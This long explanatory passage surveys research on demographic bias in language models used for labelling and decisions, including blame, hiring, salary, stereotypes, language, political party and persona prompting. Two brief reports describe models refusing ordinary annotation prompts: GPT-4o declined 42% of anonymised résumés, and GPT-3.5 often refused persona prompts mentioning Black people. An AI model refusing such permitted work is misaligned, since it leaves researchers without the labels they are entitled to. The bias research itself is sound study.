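These sentences are about what people deserve, and none describes a wrong done to someone else. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests responses to misconduct with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for a reaction. In one, the narrator has spent money meant for the winter feed of a shared beehive. Each conflict has a version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro, wrote free-form replies, which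 Gemini-3-Pro then scored. The table gives the average score for male narrators minus the average for female narrators.

| | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Puts full blame on the narrator | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of the reply that instructs or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
| Share of the reply that shows empathy | −9 points | −4 points |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

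All ten models assigned more blame to men than to women in both kinds of conflict. The gap was largest for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which assigned full blame to 77% of the men and 39% of the women in intimate conflicts.

An LLM scored the replies, and it could share the bias, since a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" usually reveals the narrator's gender. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, and 97.5% of the gaps kept their direction. Three volunteers who didn't know the narrators' gender also compared 200 pairs of replies, and the majority judgment matched the scores 76% to 83% of the time. These checks are decent evidence that the replies themselves differ. But the study didn't collect human replies to the same conflicts, so it can't show whether human advisers would be just as hard on men.

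### Blame of the actor or protection of the person harmed

In GAMA-Bench's intimate conflicts, the male narrator has a girlfriend and the female narrator has a boyfriend, so the partner's gender changes along with the narrator's. The model may blame men more for the same act, or it may take the act more seriously when it harms a woman. The gaps are smaller in the public conflicts, where only the narrator's gender changes, so greater concern for harm to women may explain part of the gap in the intimate ones. But public conflicts, such as a stolen idea at work, also differ from quarrels between partners in other ways that could explain the smaller gaps.

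Telling the two explanations apart requires four versions of each conflict, which vary the gender of the actor and of the affected person separately. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, did this with 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in all four combinations, and four models judged whether the poster was at fault. For each post, the analysis models the odds of blame as

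log odds = b₀ + b₁ × (poster is a woman) + b₂ × (other person is a woman) + b₃ × (both are women)

where b₀ varies from post to post. If models are lenient towards women who do wrong, b₁ is negative. If they protect women from harm, b₂ is positive. A mirrored test like the one for intimate conflicts compares a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man, so it measures only b₂ − b₁. A total of 2 could come entirely from protection, entirely from leniency or from any mixture of the two.

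| Model | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman | Share of b₂ − b₁ due to the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 81% |
| Qwen-32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 92% |

Both effects exist, but the protection effect is much larger. In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the models excused a male narrator when his partner was a man and blamed him when his partner was a woman.

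The odds ratio makes the effect look bigger than it is in practice. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 30% chance of blame to 80%, but it raises a 1% chance only to about 8%, and most posts were far from borderline. Changing a gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of those changes went against women, so the net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

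The rewriting also turns some mixed-sex couples into same-sex ones, which could affect the results if the models judged same-sex couples differently. But b₃, which would pick up such a difference, was small and not significant in any of the four models. A more serious limit is that Reddit's users voted only on the original posts, so there are no human verdicts on the rewritten ones to compare with the models'. Psychologists have long found that people also tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, so the models may be no more biased than human judges.

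Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten newer models, released between April 2025 and June 2026, varying only the victim's gender. They asked each model to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.4 for torturing a man and 1.2 for torturing a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7 for torturing either and for abusing a man, but averaged 1.5 for abusing a woman. Three other models each gave the same answer to all four questions every time. Each model answered each question 50 times, which shows how consistent its answers are but not how it would judge other cases. The Reddit posts are much better evidence about ordinary conflicts.

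Bolzoni and Capraro also asked the models to imagine who had written childish sentences about dolls, action figures and the like. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 attributed "feminine" sentences to boys more often than "masculine" ones to girls, while Mistral Small 4 did the opposite. GPT-5.5 showed no difference, despite its very large gap on torture, so results on one task did not predict results on the other.

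### Choosing a candidate and naming a salary

Recent commercial models mostly favour women in selection tasks. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. All the models picked women more often. The preference disappeared when neutral labels such as "Candidate A" replaced the names, and it was negligible when the models rated each résumé on its own.

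In January 2026 Rozado extended the test to 24 kinds of decision in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. It was published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative policy institute with a stake in debates about equal treatment, rather than by a scientific journal. But Rozado has released the documents and every model decision, so readers can check the counts. Twenty models chose between two people, each described in an LLM-written document. Half the decisions were favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half were unfavourable, such as a layoff or an eviction.

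| | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Woman chosen, favourable decisions | 56.4% |
| The same, without a stated gender but with names | 54.1% |
| Woman chosen, unfavourable decisions | 48.7% |
| First-listed person chosen, favourable decisions | 57.2% |

"Pro-female bias" is too broad a description, because the models favoured women for promotion but barely favoured them when choosing whom to lay off. Among the unfavourable decisions, the only significant gap was in relationship disputes, where the models blamed men more often, as they did in GAMA-Bench. The models showed no significant preference in two of the favourable decisions, medical triage and organ allocation.

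Being listed first helped a candidate slightly more than being a woman did. Each pair of documents appeared with the genders assigned both ways, so men and women came first equally often and the order effect can't have caused the gender gap. The order effect wouldn't be balanced this way for an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) partly replicate this result in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of men's and women's names. The women averaged 0.16 points more on a ten-point scale, and the preference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. This gap is also small, but the models rated one candidate at a time, so individual rating doesn't always remove the gap. Telling the models to ignore gender barely changed it. Removing the names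 nearly eliminated it, but GPT-4o then refused to answer 42% of the prompts.

In other selection tasks, models favoured men. Techstrong's *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men* describes a study of six smaller open models and 332,044 Indian job advertisements. When choosing between equally qualified candidates, the models called back women less often, especially for better-paid jobs. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), GPT-4o selected references for papers. It chose men's work more often than expected when either gender was in the minority among the candidates. It showed no significant preference when the numbers were equal, so a test with equal numbers, the natural design, would have missed the bias.

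Models also tend to estimate higher pay for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history in all 12. Five older models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

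However, those versions differed in wording as well as names, with adjectives like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues therefore crossed gender with wording on 300 résumés, so that some men were described as empathetic and some women as decisive. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The headline figure therefore overstates the effect of being a woman.

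The results of the 2025 study of salary advice are less uniform than its conclusion suggests. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of persona, field and seniority, always for a job in Denver. Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures for men and women differed significantly in at most half of the ten jobs, and GPT-4o Mini's in only one. Even so, this study and the résumé study together show a clear bias in one direction, opposite to that in most of the hiring results.

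A plausible reason is that suggesting a salary partly involves predicting the labour market, where women earn less, while choosing a candidate involves evaluating a person, and post-training is more likely to have changed how models evaluate people. None of these experiments tests that explanation. If it is right, models should tend to favour men when they estimate facts about the world, and women when they assign praise or blame.

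### Religion, age, disability and nationality

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for stereotypes without deciding beforehand which ones to look for. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a religion, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three LLMs then extracted the character's other traits from the finished story. To measure how strongly a fixed trait *a* brings in another trait *b*, the researchers used

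lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 4% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 across all models and languages. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

By those ratings, every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve models linked Jewish characters to finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters to the arts. A link between poverty and disability appeared in all ten languages. Larger and more capable models did no better. Several of them score almost perfectly on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, so a good BBQ score doesn't predict what a model writes.

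The same models also rated how harmful the associations were, using the instructions given to the human raters. This test is more relevant to annotation than the stories are, because it is an ordinary labelling task with human labels for comparison. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. But the models rated stereotypes about religion, age, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues note that gender has long been a focus of safety training.

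This pattern can distort a study that counts harmful posts. Suppose human raters give ageist and sexist posts a 4 out of 5, and the study counts everything from 4 upwards as harmful. If a model gives the ageist posts a 3 and the sexist posts a 5, the study would find that sexism is common on the platform and ageism is rare. The evidence is limited, because only about eight people rated each association, all in Britain, and they judged pairs of traits rather than real posts. It is still a good reason to check the model's labels separately for each kind of target.

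**Age** is hard to test with matched pairs because it is tied to experience. If one applicant graduated in 1985 and the other in 2015, the older one has either 30 more years of work or an unexplained gap. It is therefore hard to tell whether ChatGPT gave older applicants higher scores because of age itself. Age is easier to isolate in texts where experience doesn't matter, such as a complaint to a bank by someone who says they are 28 or 71.

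In a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues, cited by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when **disability**-related awards were added. The résumé was otherwise identical and now had more awards, so the result is hard to explain without prejudice. Keita and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which human employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. A model that accurately predicted employers' decisions would therefore penalise these applicants too.

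**Nationality and migration status** had clearer effects on salary advice than gender did. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini suggested different salaries to expatriates, migrants and refugees in nearly every job, and refugees usually got the lowest. Across all the personas, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about 20. "Expatriate" and "refugee" suggest different levels of wealth and choice as well as legal status, much as first names suggest more than race.

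### The language of the text

Language can affect labels simply because a model is less proficient in some languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven LLM judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. Professional translators had prepared the questions, so the content was the same in every language. The judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some had close to chance accuracy. The gap was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects like psychology and business.

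If a model is less accurate for one group than another, its labels can differ between the groups even if it has no preference for either. In an invented example, 10% of posts are toxic in both English and Swahili. A model that mislabels 5% of English posts, whether toxic or not, would call 14% of them toxic (9.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly). If it mislabels 20% of Swahili posts in the same way, it would call 26% of them toxic. The results would show a 12-point difference between two equally toxic sets of posts.

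When the two answers were in different languages, most judges also preferred the English one. Zhou and colleagues measured this preference by comparing accuracy in two conditions:

English preference = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first condition and 65% in the second has a preference of 20 points. When the question was in the other language, Aya-Expanse-32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B usually favoured the language of the question.

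LLM judges prefer English partly because English text is more predictable to them, but in a detailed analysis of M-Prometheus-14B, a preference remained when both answers were equally predictable. Developers who compare chatbots in several languages therefore have reason to avoid pairs that mix languages wherever they can.

The language of the prompt also changes which stereotypes appear. About half of a model's harmful associations in *StereoTales* appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, for instance, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated. An audit in English is therefore a poor guide to a model's biases on Hindi texts.

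### The party of a speaker

Political texts often identify the speaker's party, and a model may base its label on the party rather than on what the text says. Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested this by repeating, with language models, an experiment first run on human coders of political statements. Naming a party changed the models' labels even for centre-left and centre-right parties, whereas the human coders had been biased only when the party was extreme.

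A model can be right to change a sentence's label when the speaker's party changes. "We will finally fix the immigration system" can mean stricter rules from one party and looser rules from another, so a researcher needs to know the party to tell what the speaker is proposing, but not to judge whether the sentence is hostile. Before anyone can call the model biased, the codebook has to state whether coders may use the speaker's party.

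The test needs three versions of each statement, one with each party's name and one with no party. Suppose the model labels 40% of statements hostile without a name, 41% with party A's name and 52% with party B's. Comparing only the two parties would show an 11-point gap. The version without a party shows that the gap arises because party B's name raises the rate by 12 points, while party A's name barely changes it. Deleting the names before annotation is easy and usually worth doing, although slogans and favourite topics may still identify the speaker.

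### Which traits to test

No one can test for every trait. To choose among them, a tester can sensibly start by reading a few hundred of the texts and noting what they reveal about people. The model can only treat people differently based on something in its prompt, including indirect cues like a church or a graduation year. Anonymous product reviews, for example, may reveal the writer's language and dialect but rarely their religion.

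It also helps to check that the model detects the cue. Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess the candidate's ethnic group in 504 of the study's résumés. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. If a bias test with résumés like these finds no bias against Native Americans, the models may not have detected the cue.

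The next traits to test are those the study compares, because a bias there directly distorts the result. If the research question is whether party A's politicians are more hostile than party B's, a 5-point party bias in the labels becomes a 5-point error in the estimated difference. A bias on another trait matters less, but it still matters if the trait is unevenly distributed across the groups being compared. Suppose the model labels men's speeches hostile 4 percentage points more often than identical speeches by women, and men are 80% of party A's speakers but 50% of party B's. The bias then adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points to party A's hostility rate relative to party B's.

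When labels have consequences for people, some traits need testing whatever the research question. A platform that deletes posts or an employer that screens applicants should test for bias by the traits that the law protects where it operates, even if nobody plans to publish a comparison. Disability and religion are easy to overlook because most published audits concentrate on gender and race.

Separate tests of two traits can miss a bias that affects only their combination. In the large résumé audit, five models favoured women overall, and Black women scored higher while Black men scored lower. The researchers stress this disadvantage for Black men in their VoxDev article, *AI in hiring*.

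The salary study also combined traits. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the models suggested significantly more to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee". This shows that disadvantages can accumulate, but all three traits changed together, so it can't show whether the combination costs more than the sum of its parts. That question requires every combination of the traits and a comparison of gaps:

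interaction = (Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)

Estimating how much the race gap differs between women and men takes far more data than estimating a single gap. Suppose a tester has 2,000 matched pairs that differ in race, half with women's names and half with men's, and the two labels differ in 10% of pairs. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points for the overall race gap and 2.0 points for the gap among women or among men. For the difference between those two gaps, it is 2.8 points, twice the margin for the overall gap. Reducing that to 1.4 points takes 8,000 pairs. If this difference is half as large as the overall gap, detecting it as reliably as 2,000 pairs detect the overall gap takes 32,000 pairs.

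Gao and colleagues crossed race with gender in their hiring audit, which gave them 48,048 pairs that differ only in gender, half with Black names and half with white ones. If the name changed the answer in 6% of pairs, the margin of error for the interaction between race and gender would be about 0.4 percentage points. Few annotation projects can run a test that size for more than one or two combinations, and five traits with three values each make 243 groups. It is better to test the combination most likely to matter given the texts and the research question, and to report the others as untested.

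## Checking whose judgments the model reproduces

A matched-pair test changes the person in the text, so it can't detect whether a model's ratings are closer to those of one group of readers than another. Suppose a model rates a joke 2 out of 5 for offensiveness, whoever tells it. If white readers would also rate the joke 2 and Black readers would rate it 3, the model reproduces the white readers' judgment without being told to answer as a white reader.

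An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023), compared models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups, on topics from abortion to automation. The mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the prompt told the model which group to represent. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, such as people over 65 and widowed people. Later studies made the same comparison for annotation.

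### Error, correlation and exact matches

The test needs texts that several groups of people have labelled, along with a record of each rater's traits. The model labels the same texts without a persona, and the tester compares its labels with each group's. In this invented example, the groups' average ratings of four comments are whole numbers:

| | Ratings of the four comments | Average error | Correlation | Exact matches |
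|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Group A | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 3 of 4 |
| Group B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |

The average error is the mean absolute difference between the model's ratings and the group's. The model is much closer to group A by average error but closer to group B by correlation, because correlation is not affected by group B rating everything a point higher. Someone counting offensive comments should look at the error, but correlation is enough for ranking them.

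The choice of measure can reverse a finding in real data too. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on five datasets of offensive or hateful language. In four of the five, the models' labels correlated more strongly with women's average ratings than with men's. But across all the datasets, exact matches with individual annotators' labels were slightly less common for women than for men.

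### The gap between Black and white raters

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, POPQUORN, for which Americans rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness, both from 1 to 5. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, compared nine models, from FLAN-T5 to GPT-4, with the average ratings of each group. For each comparison they fitted

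|model's rating − group's average rating| = text effect + β × group

where β is how much further the model is from, say, Black raters than from white ones. The text effect absorbs how hard each text is to predict for everyone. The models were generally closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters on both tasks. On politeness, most were also somewhat closer to women than to men.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same dataset. The models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' than from white raters', and their politeness ratings were about 0.15 points further. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Schäfer and colleagues found no significant gap for Asian raters or for women. The results may differ because they tested different models, compared the models'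 ratings with individual ratings instead of group averages, or adjusted for age, education and occupation together.

In their results, the distance on offensiveness also grew with the rater's age, by about 0.01 points per year, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. The gaps by education were larger, up to 0.57 points on politeness, but they are measured against people who hadn't finished high school, and that group gave only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings.

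Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion, that underrepresenting particular groups "is not a substantial concern". They tested three models on four datasets, including both parts of POPQUORN, and counted exact matches with individual raters. The models matched white raters more often on POPQUORN, but non-white raters more often on toxicity labels from the NLPositionality project. The estimated probability of a match was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. Disagreement among raters predicted a mismatch far better than any demographic trait did.

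That conclusion goes too far, partly because Brown and colleagues combined all non-white raters into one group. In the NLPositionality data, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.66 with white raters' labels, 0.65 with Asian raters' and 0.41 with Black raters'. Black people made up 7% of that dataset, so combining all non-white raters could easily hide their lower agreement with the model.

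A small difference in exact matches can also go together with a sizeable error in a group's average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in raters' labels for the same text, in any of three datasets. For sexism labels, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, attribute about 8% of the variation to raters' demographics. Traits are therefore of little use for predicting what one person will say. Averages are different, because individual quirks cancel out. Wang and colleagues write the expected squared error against the average of *n* raters as

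squared error = (model's error about the expected rating)² + σ² / n

where σ² is the variance of individual ratings that traits can't explain. Suppose σ is 1 and the model is 0.2 points too low for some group. Against a single rater, the squared error is 0.04 + 1, so the bias accounts for only 4% of it. Against the average of 100 raters it is 0.04 + 0.01, and the bias accounts for 80%. Brown and colleagues' result is reassuring for someone predicting individual labels, but much less so for someone estimating what a group thinks.

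The best evidence for a consistent gap is Alipour and colleagues' comparison of about 220,000 labels. Of all the differences by gender and ethnicity, only the one between Black and white raters had the same direction in all five datasets. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. The other studies share raters, so they can't simply be counted as separate confirmations. Brown and colleagues count 262 people who rated offensiveness for POPQUORN, of whom 65 weren't white. If the few dozen Black raters among them happened to be unusually strict, every study of that dataset would find the same gap.

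### Gaps that don't come from the model

A model can seem closer to one group's ratings than to another's only because the first group has more raters. A POPQUORN comment has about nine ratings, typically seven from white raters and one from a Black rater. Suppose a model always gives each group's expected rating, and individual ratings vary normally around it with a standard deviation of 1. The model's average absolute error against the mean of n raters is then about 0.8/√n, which is 0.30 for seven raters and 0.80 for one. The model would seem half a point further from Black raters than from white raters, although it has no bias.

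This affects Sun and colleagues' error measure, which uses group averages, and Alipour and colleagues' correlations. It doesn't affect Schäfer and colleagues' comparison, which uses individual ratings. Anyone who needs averages can draw the same number of ratings from each group for each text. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did this for 23 open models, keeping one random rating per group and repeating the draw 20 times. In the 12 models with post-training, the gap between white and Black raters shrank, but all 12 remained closer to white raters. In the models without post-training, much of the gap disappeared, and in a few it reversed.

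A gap can also appear because the two groups rated **different texts**. In an invented example, a model matches 80% of labels on easy comments and 50% on hard ones, whoever the rater is. If 70% of the comments that white raters saw were easy, but only 40% of those that Black raters saw, the model would match 71% of white raters' labels and 62% of Black raters' labels. The tester can avoid this by using only texts that both groups rated, or by including an effect for each text, as Sun and colleagues did.

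**Disagreement within a group** is harder to deal with, because even a model that matches two groups' averages exactly will be further from individual raters in the group whose ratings vary more. A useful benchmark is the average difference between ratings by members of the same group. If Black raters differ from each other by 0.9 points on average and the model differs from them by the same amount, it does as well as another Black rater would.

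**Having few raters** makes the margin of error wider than you would expect from the number of labels, because some people are consistently stricter than others. With 35 raters whose strictness has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the group's average has a 95% margin of about 0.2 points, even if each rater labelled hundreds of comments. That is as large as the gap on offensiveness that Schäfer and colleagues found. The margin should therefore come from resampling raters, or from a model with an effect for each rater.

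Alipour and colleagues adjusted for several of these factors at once. Gender, ethnicity and dataset explained very little of whether a model matched a rater's label (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the text's difficulty, the rater's strictness, agreement within the rater's group and the label itself raised this to 0.213. Part of that increase is automatic, because they measured difficulty by how much raters disagreed, and when raters disagree, no single label can match most of them.

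The gap between Black and white raters widened after the adjustment, with its coefficient going from −0.07 to −0.12. If the model matches a white rater's label 60% of the time, a coefficient of −0.12 means it matches an otherwise similar Black rater's label about 57% of the time.

Comparing "otherwise similar" raters is a problem when the similarity includes strictness. If Black raters give higher ratings because they find the comments more offensive, their strictness is part of the difference the tester is looking for, so adjusting for it removes some of that difference. It makes sense to adjust for the texts and the number of raters in every analysis, and to report results with and without adjusting for strictness.

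*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates strictness explicitly. In simplified form,

log odds of a higher rating = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that step of the scale

The method estimates all these terms together, so it can compare raters who saw different comments, as long as enough comments have ratings from several people. The analysis also lets an LLM rater's severity vary with the group a comment attacks, and 82 of these 126 adjustments were significant. A model can therefore match a rater group's severity on average and still be too strict about attacks on some targets and too lenient about attacks on others.

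### Telling the model who it is

A persona prompt that names the rater's traits is an obvious but unreliable remedy. Sun and colleagues asked models, for example, "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Such prompts brought GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4, closer to Black raters on offensiveness, and they moved both models further from Black raters on politeness. Some models, particularly GPT-3.5, also fairly often refused to answer, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that simple personas often failed to improve sexism labels and sometimes made them worse.

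Adding more traits does not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the recorded traits on five tasks with five small models, and the full set was never the best choice. For toxicity, naming the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation raised Mistral's kappa from 0.28 to 0.32. For politeness, four of the five models did best without a persona, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.35 to 0.25.

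The conclusion that one to three traits work best comes from a comparison that favours small sets. The toxicity data include eight traits, which give 92 combinations of one to three traits but only one combination of all eight. The best of 92 results will usually beat a single result by luck alone. Anyone who picks traits this way should check the best combination on labels that were not used to choose it.

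Schäfer and colleagues, in contrast, report that personas have an effect. Changing a prompt in almost any way can change some labels, so they also gave the models *placebo* traits that shouldn't matter, such as a height, a star sign and a house number. If "you live in house number 13" changes the labels as much as "you are 70 years old" does, the change is noise from the longer prompt. In an invented example, real traits move ratings by 0.25 points on average and placebo traits by 0.20, so only about 0.05 points could be due to what the traits mean.

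The real traits moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points on offensiveness and 0.25 on politeness. Some traits had larger effects than others. Claude's politeness ratings, for instance, changed more as the persona got older. No particular placebo value stood out for the size of its effect, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the content of a persona. This doesn't contradict the findings of no benefit, because the study measured how far the labels moved, not whether they moved closer to those given by raters with the same traits.

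Occhipinti and colleagues measured both. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of the group gave. For models with post-training, personas had almost no effect on agreement when averaged over all groups, but agreement rose slightly for men and white raters and fell for women, Asian raters and above all Black raters. The table shows why, using their results converted to points on the five-point scale. "Real" is how far the group's average is from that of all raters, and "persona" is how far naming the group moved the models' ratings.

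| | Offensiveness: real | Offensiveness: persona | Politeness: real | Politeness: persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Women rated the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models gave higher ratings when told to answer as a woman. The models exaggerated a real difference in Black raters' judgments by about half. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the models rated them as more polite when told to answer as an Asian person.

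Personas can also improve agreement for reasons unrelated to the group. Without a persona, the models rated the emails' politeness at about 2.5 on average, while people rated it 3.3, so almost any increase brought the models closer. Yet only 5 of 11 personas moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A second prompt, in which the model states its traits in an interview, did worse than the first, lowering agreement for all 16 groups in the models with post-training.

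The most favourable results come from Wang and colleagues, who had nine models predict whether each rater would call a text offensive. Adding the rater's traits left accuracy on individual raters at 59%, but it reduced the squared error in the predicted share of raters who would call a text offensive from 0.191 to 0.132. The error fell to 0.128 when the model also had to reason about how the text might strike such a person. Wang and colleagues use their error formula to explain that averaging removes individual noise and reveals a small demographic signal.

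Part of the gain may also come from personas making the model's answers vary at random. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same yes or no for every rater. If 30% of raters call a comment offensive and the model always answers "no", the squared error is 0.09. If personas flip a fifth of its answers at random, 20% become "yes" and the squared error falls to 0.01, even though the personas added no information about the raters. The prompts with reasoning recovered some real differences between groups in overall strictness. But in predicting which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently, they were less than four percentage points better than chance.

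Placebo traits would help to separate these explanations. An even stricter control is to shuffle the profiles so that each rater's prompt contains another rater's profile, which keeps the wording and variety of the personas but breaks their link to the right person. A persona prompt is worth using for annotation only if prompts with the correct profiles reproduce the group's labels better than prompts with shuffled ones. The result also applies only to prompts that ask the model to answer as one member of a group. Amin and colleagues had models estimate what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, which is a different task.

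## Choosing between a model and human raters

*Perspective-taking* means estimating how a group would judge something, such as what share of women would call a comment toxic. Both people and models can do it. Amin and colleagues make the strongest case for using a model, arguing that one estimate from a good model can be closer to the group's true share than the labels of a few of its members. Each member reports only their own opinion, and a handful of opinions can easily miss the group's average by a wide margin.

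### The break-even point

Suppose 60% of a group would call a comment toxic. A randomly chosen member's label, 1 for "toxic" or 0 for "not toxic", differs from the true share of 0.6 by either 0.4 or 0.6. The label's expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

To compare this with a model, recall that μ is the systematic error of an estimate, V its variance and γ the correlation between the remaining errors of different estimates. The average of *k* estimates still has the systematic error μ, and its variance is

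[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V / k

because the *k* estimates contribute *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances. Adding the squared bias, μ², gives the error formula used earlier for repeated answers from one model, in which only the last term shrinks as *k* grows.

Randomly chosen members who give their own opinion have no bias and no shared error as a measure of their group, so the error of *k* labels is 0.24/k. A model that returns nearly the same number every time has a negligible V, which leaves μ². The two are equally accurate when

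k = p(1 − p) / μ²

where *p* is the group's true share.

| Model's bias | Squared error | Raters with the same error if 60% say "toxic" | The same if 95% say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | about 4 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 24 | about 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 96 | 19 |

The model's advantage is largest on comments that raters disagree about. When nearly everyone agrees, one or two raters usually give the right answer, and a model that is 25 points off does worse than a single person.

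Human labeling can be expensive for large datasets, even when each label is cheap. Amin and colleagues paid $1.40 for 24 labels, or about 6 cents each. At that rate, 24 labels for each of 10,000 comments would cost $14,000 before fees.

However, this calculation applies to one comment at a time. A researcher who only wants the overall share of "toxic" judgments across all 10,000 comments doesn't need 24 labels for each. If a model is 10 points too high on every comment, its overall estimate is 10 points too high. If the overall share is 60%, an estimate from 24 labels in total, each from a different random member on a random comment, would typically be off by about as much. With 240 labels, the typical error would be about 3 points. A model is most useful when a project needs an estimate for every comment and can afford only a few raters per comment.

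### What 120 comments showed

The main experiment used 120 online comments, balanced by toxicity and the group they targeted. About 55 women and 55 men had labelled each comment in an earlier study by Duan and colleagues. Amin and colleagues added non-binary raters, but could recruit only about 15 per comment. Other people estimated what percentage of a group would call each comment toxic, and models answered the same question with the same definitions. Neither the people estimating nor the models saw the labels. To simulate small budgets, the researchers repeatedly drew between one and ten answers per comment and measured how far their average was from the full group's.

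GPT models had lower error than a single human, whether that person gave their own opinion or estimated the group's. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

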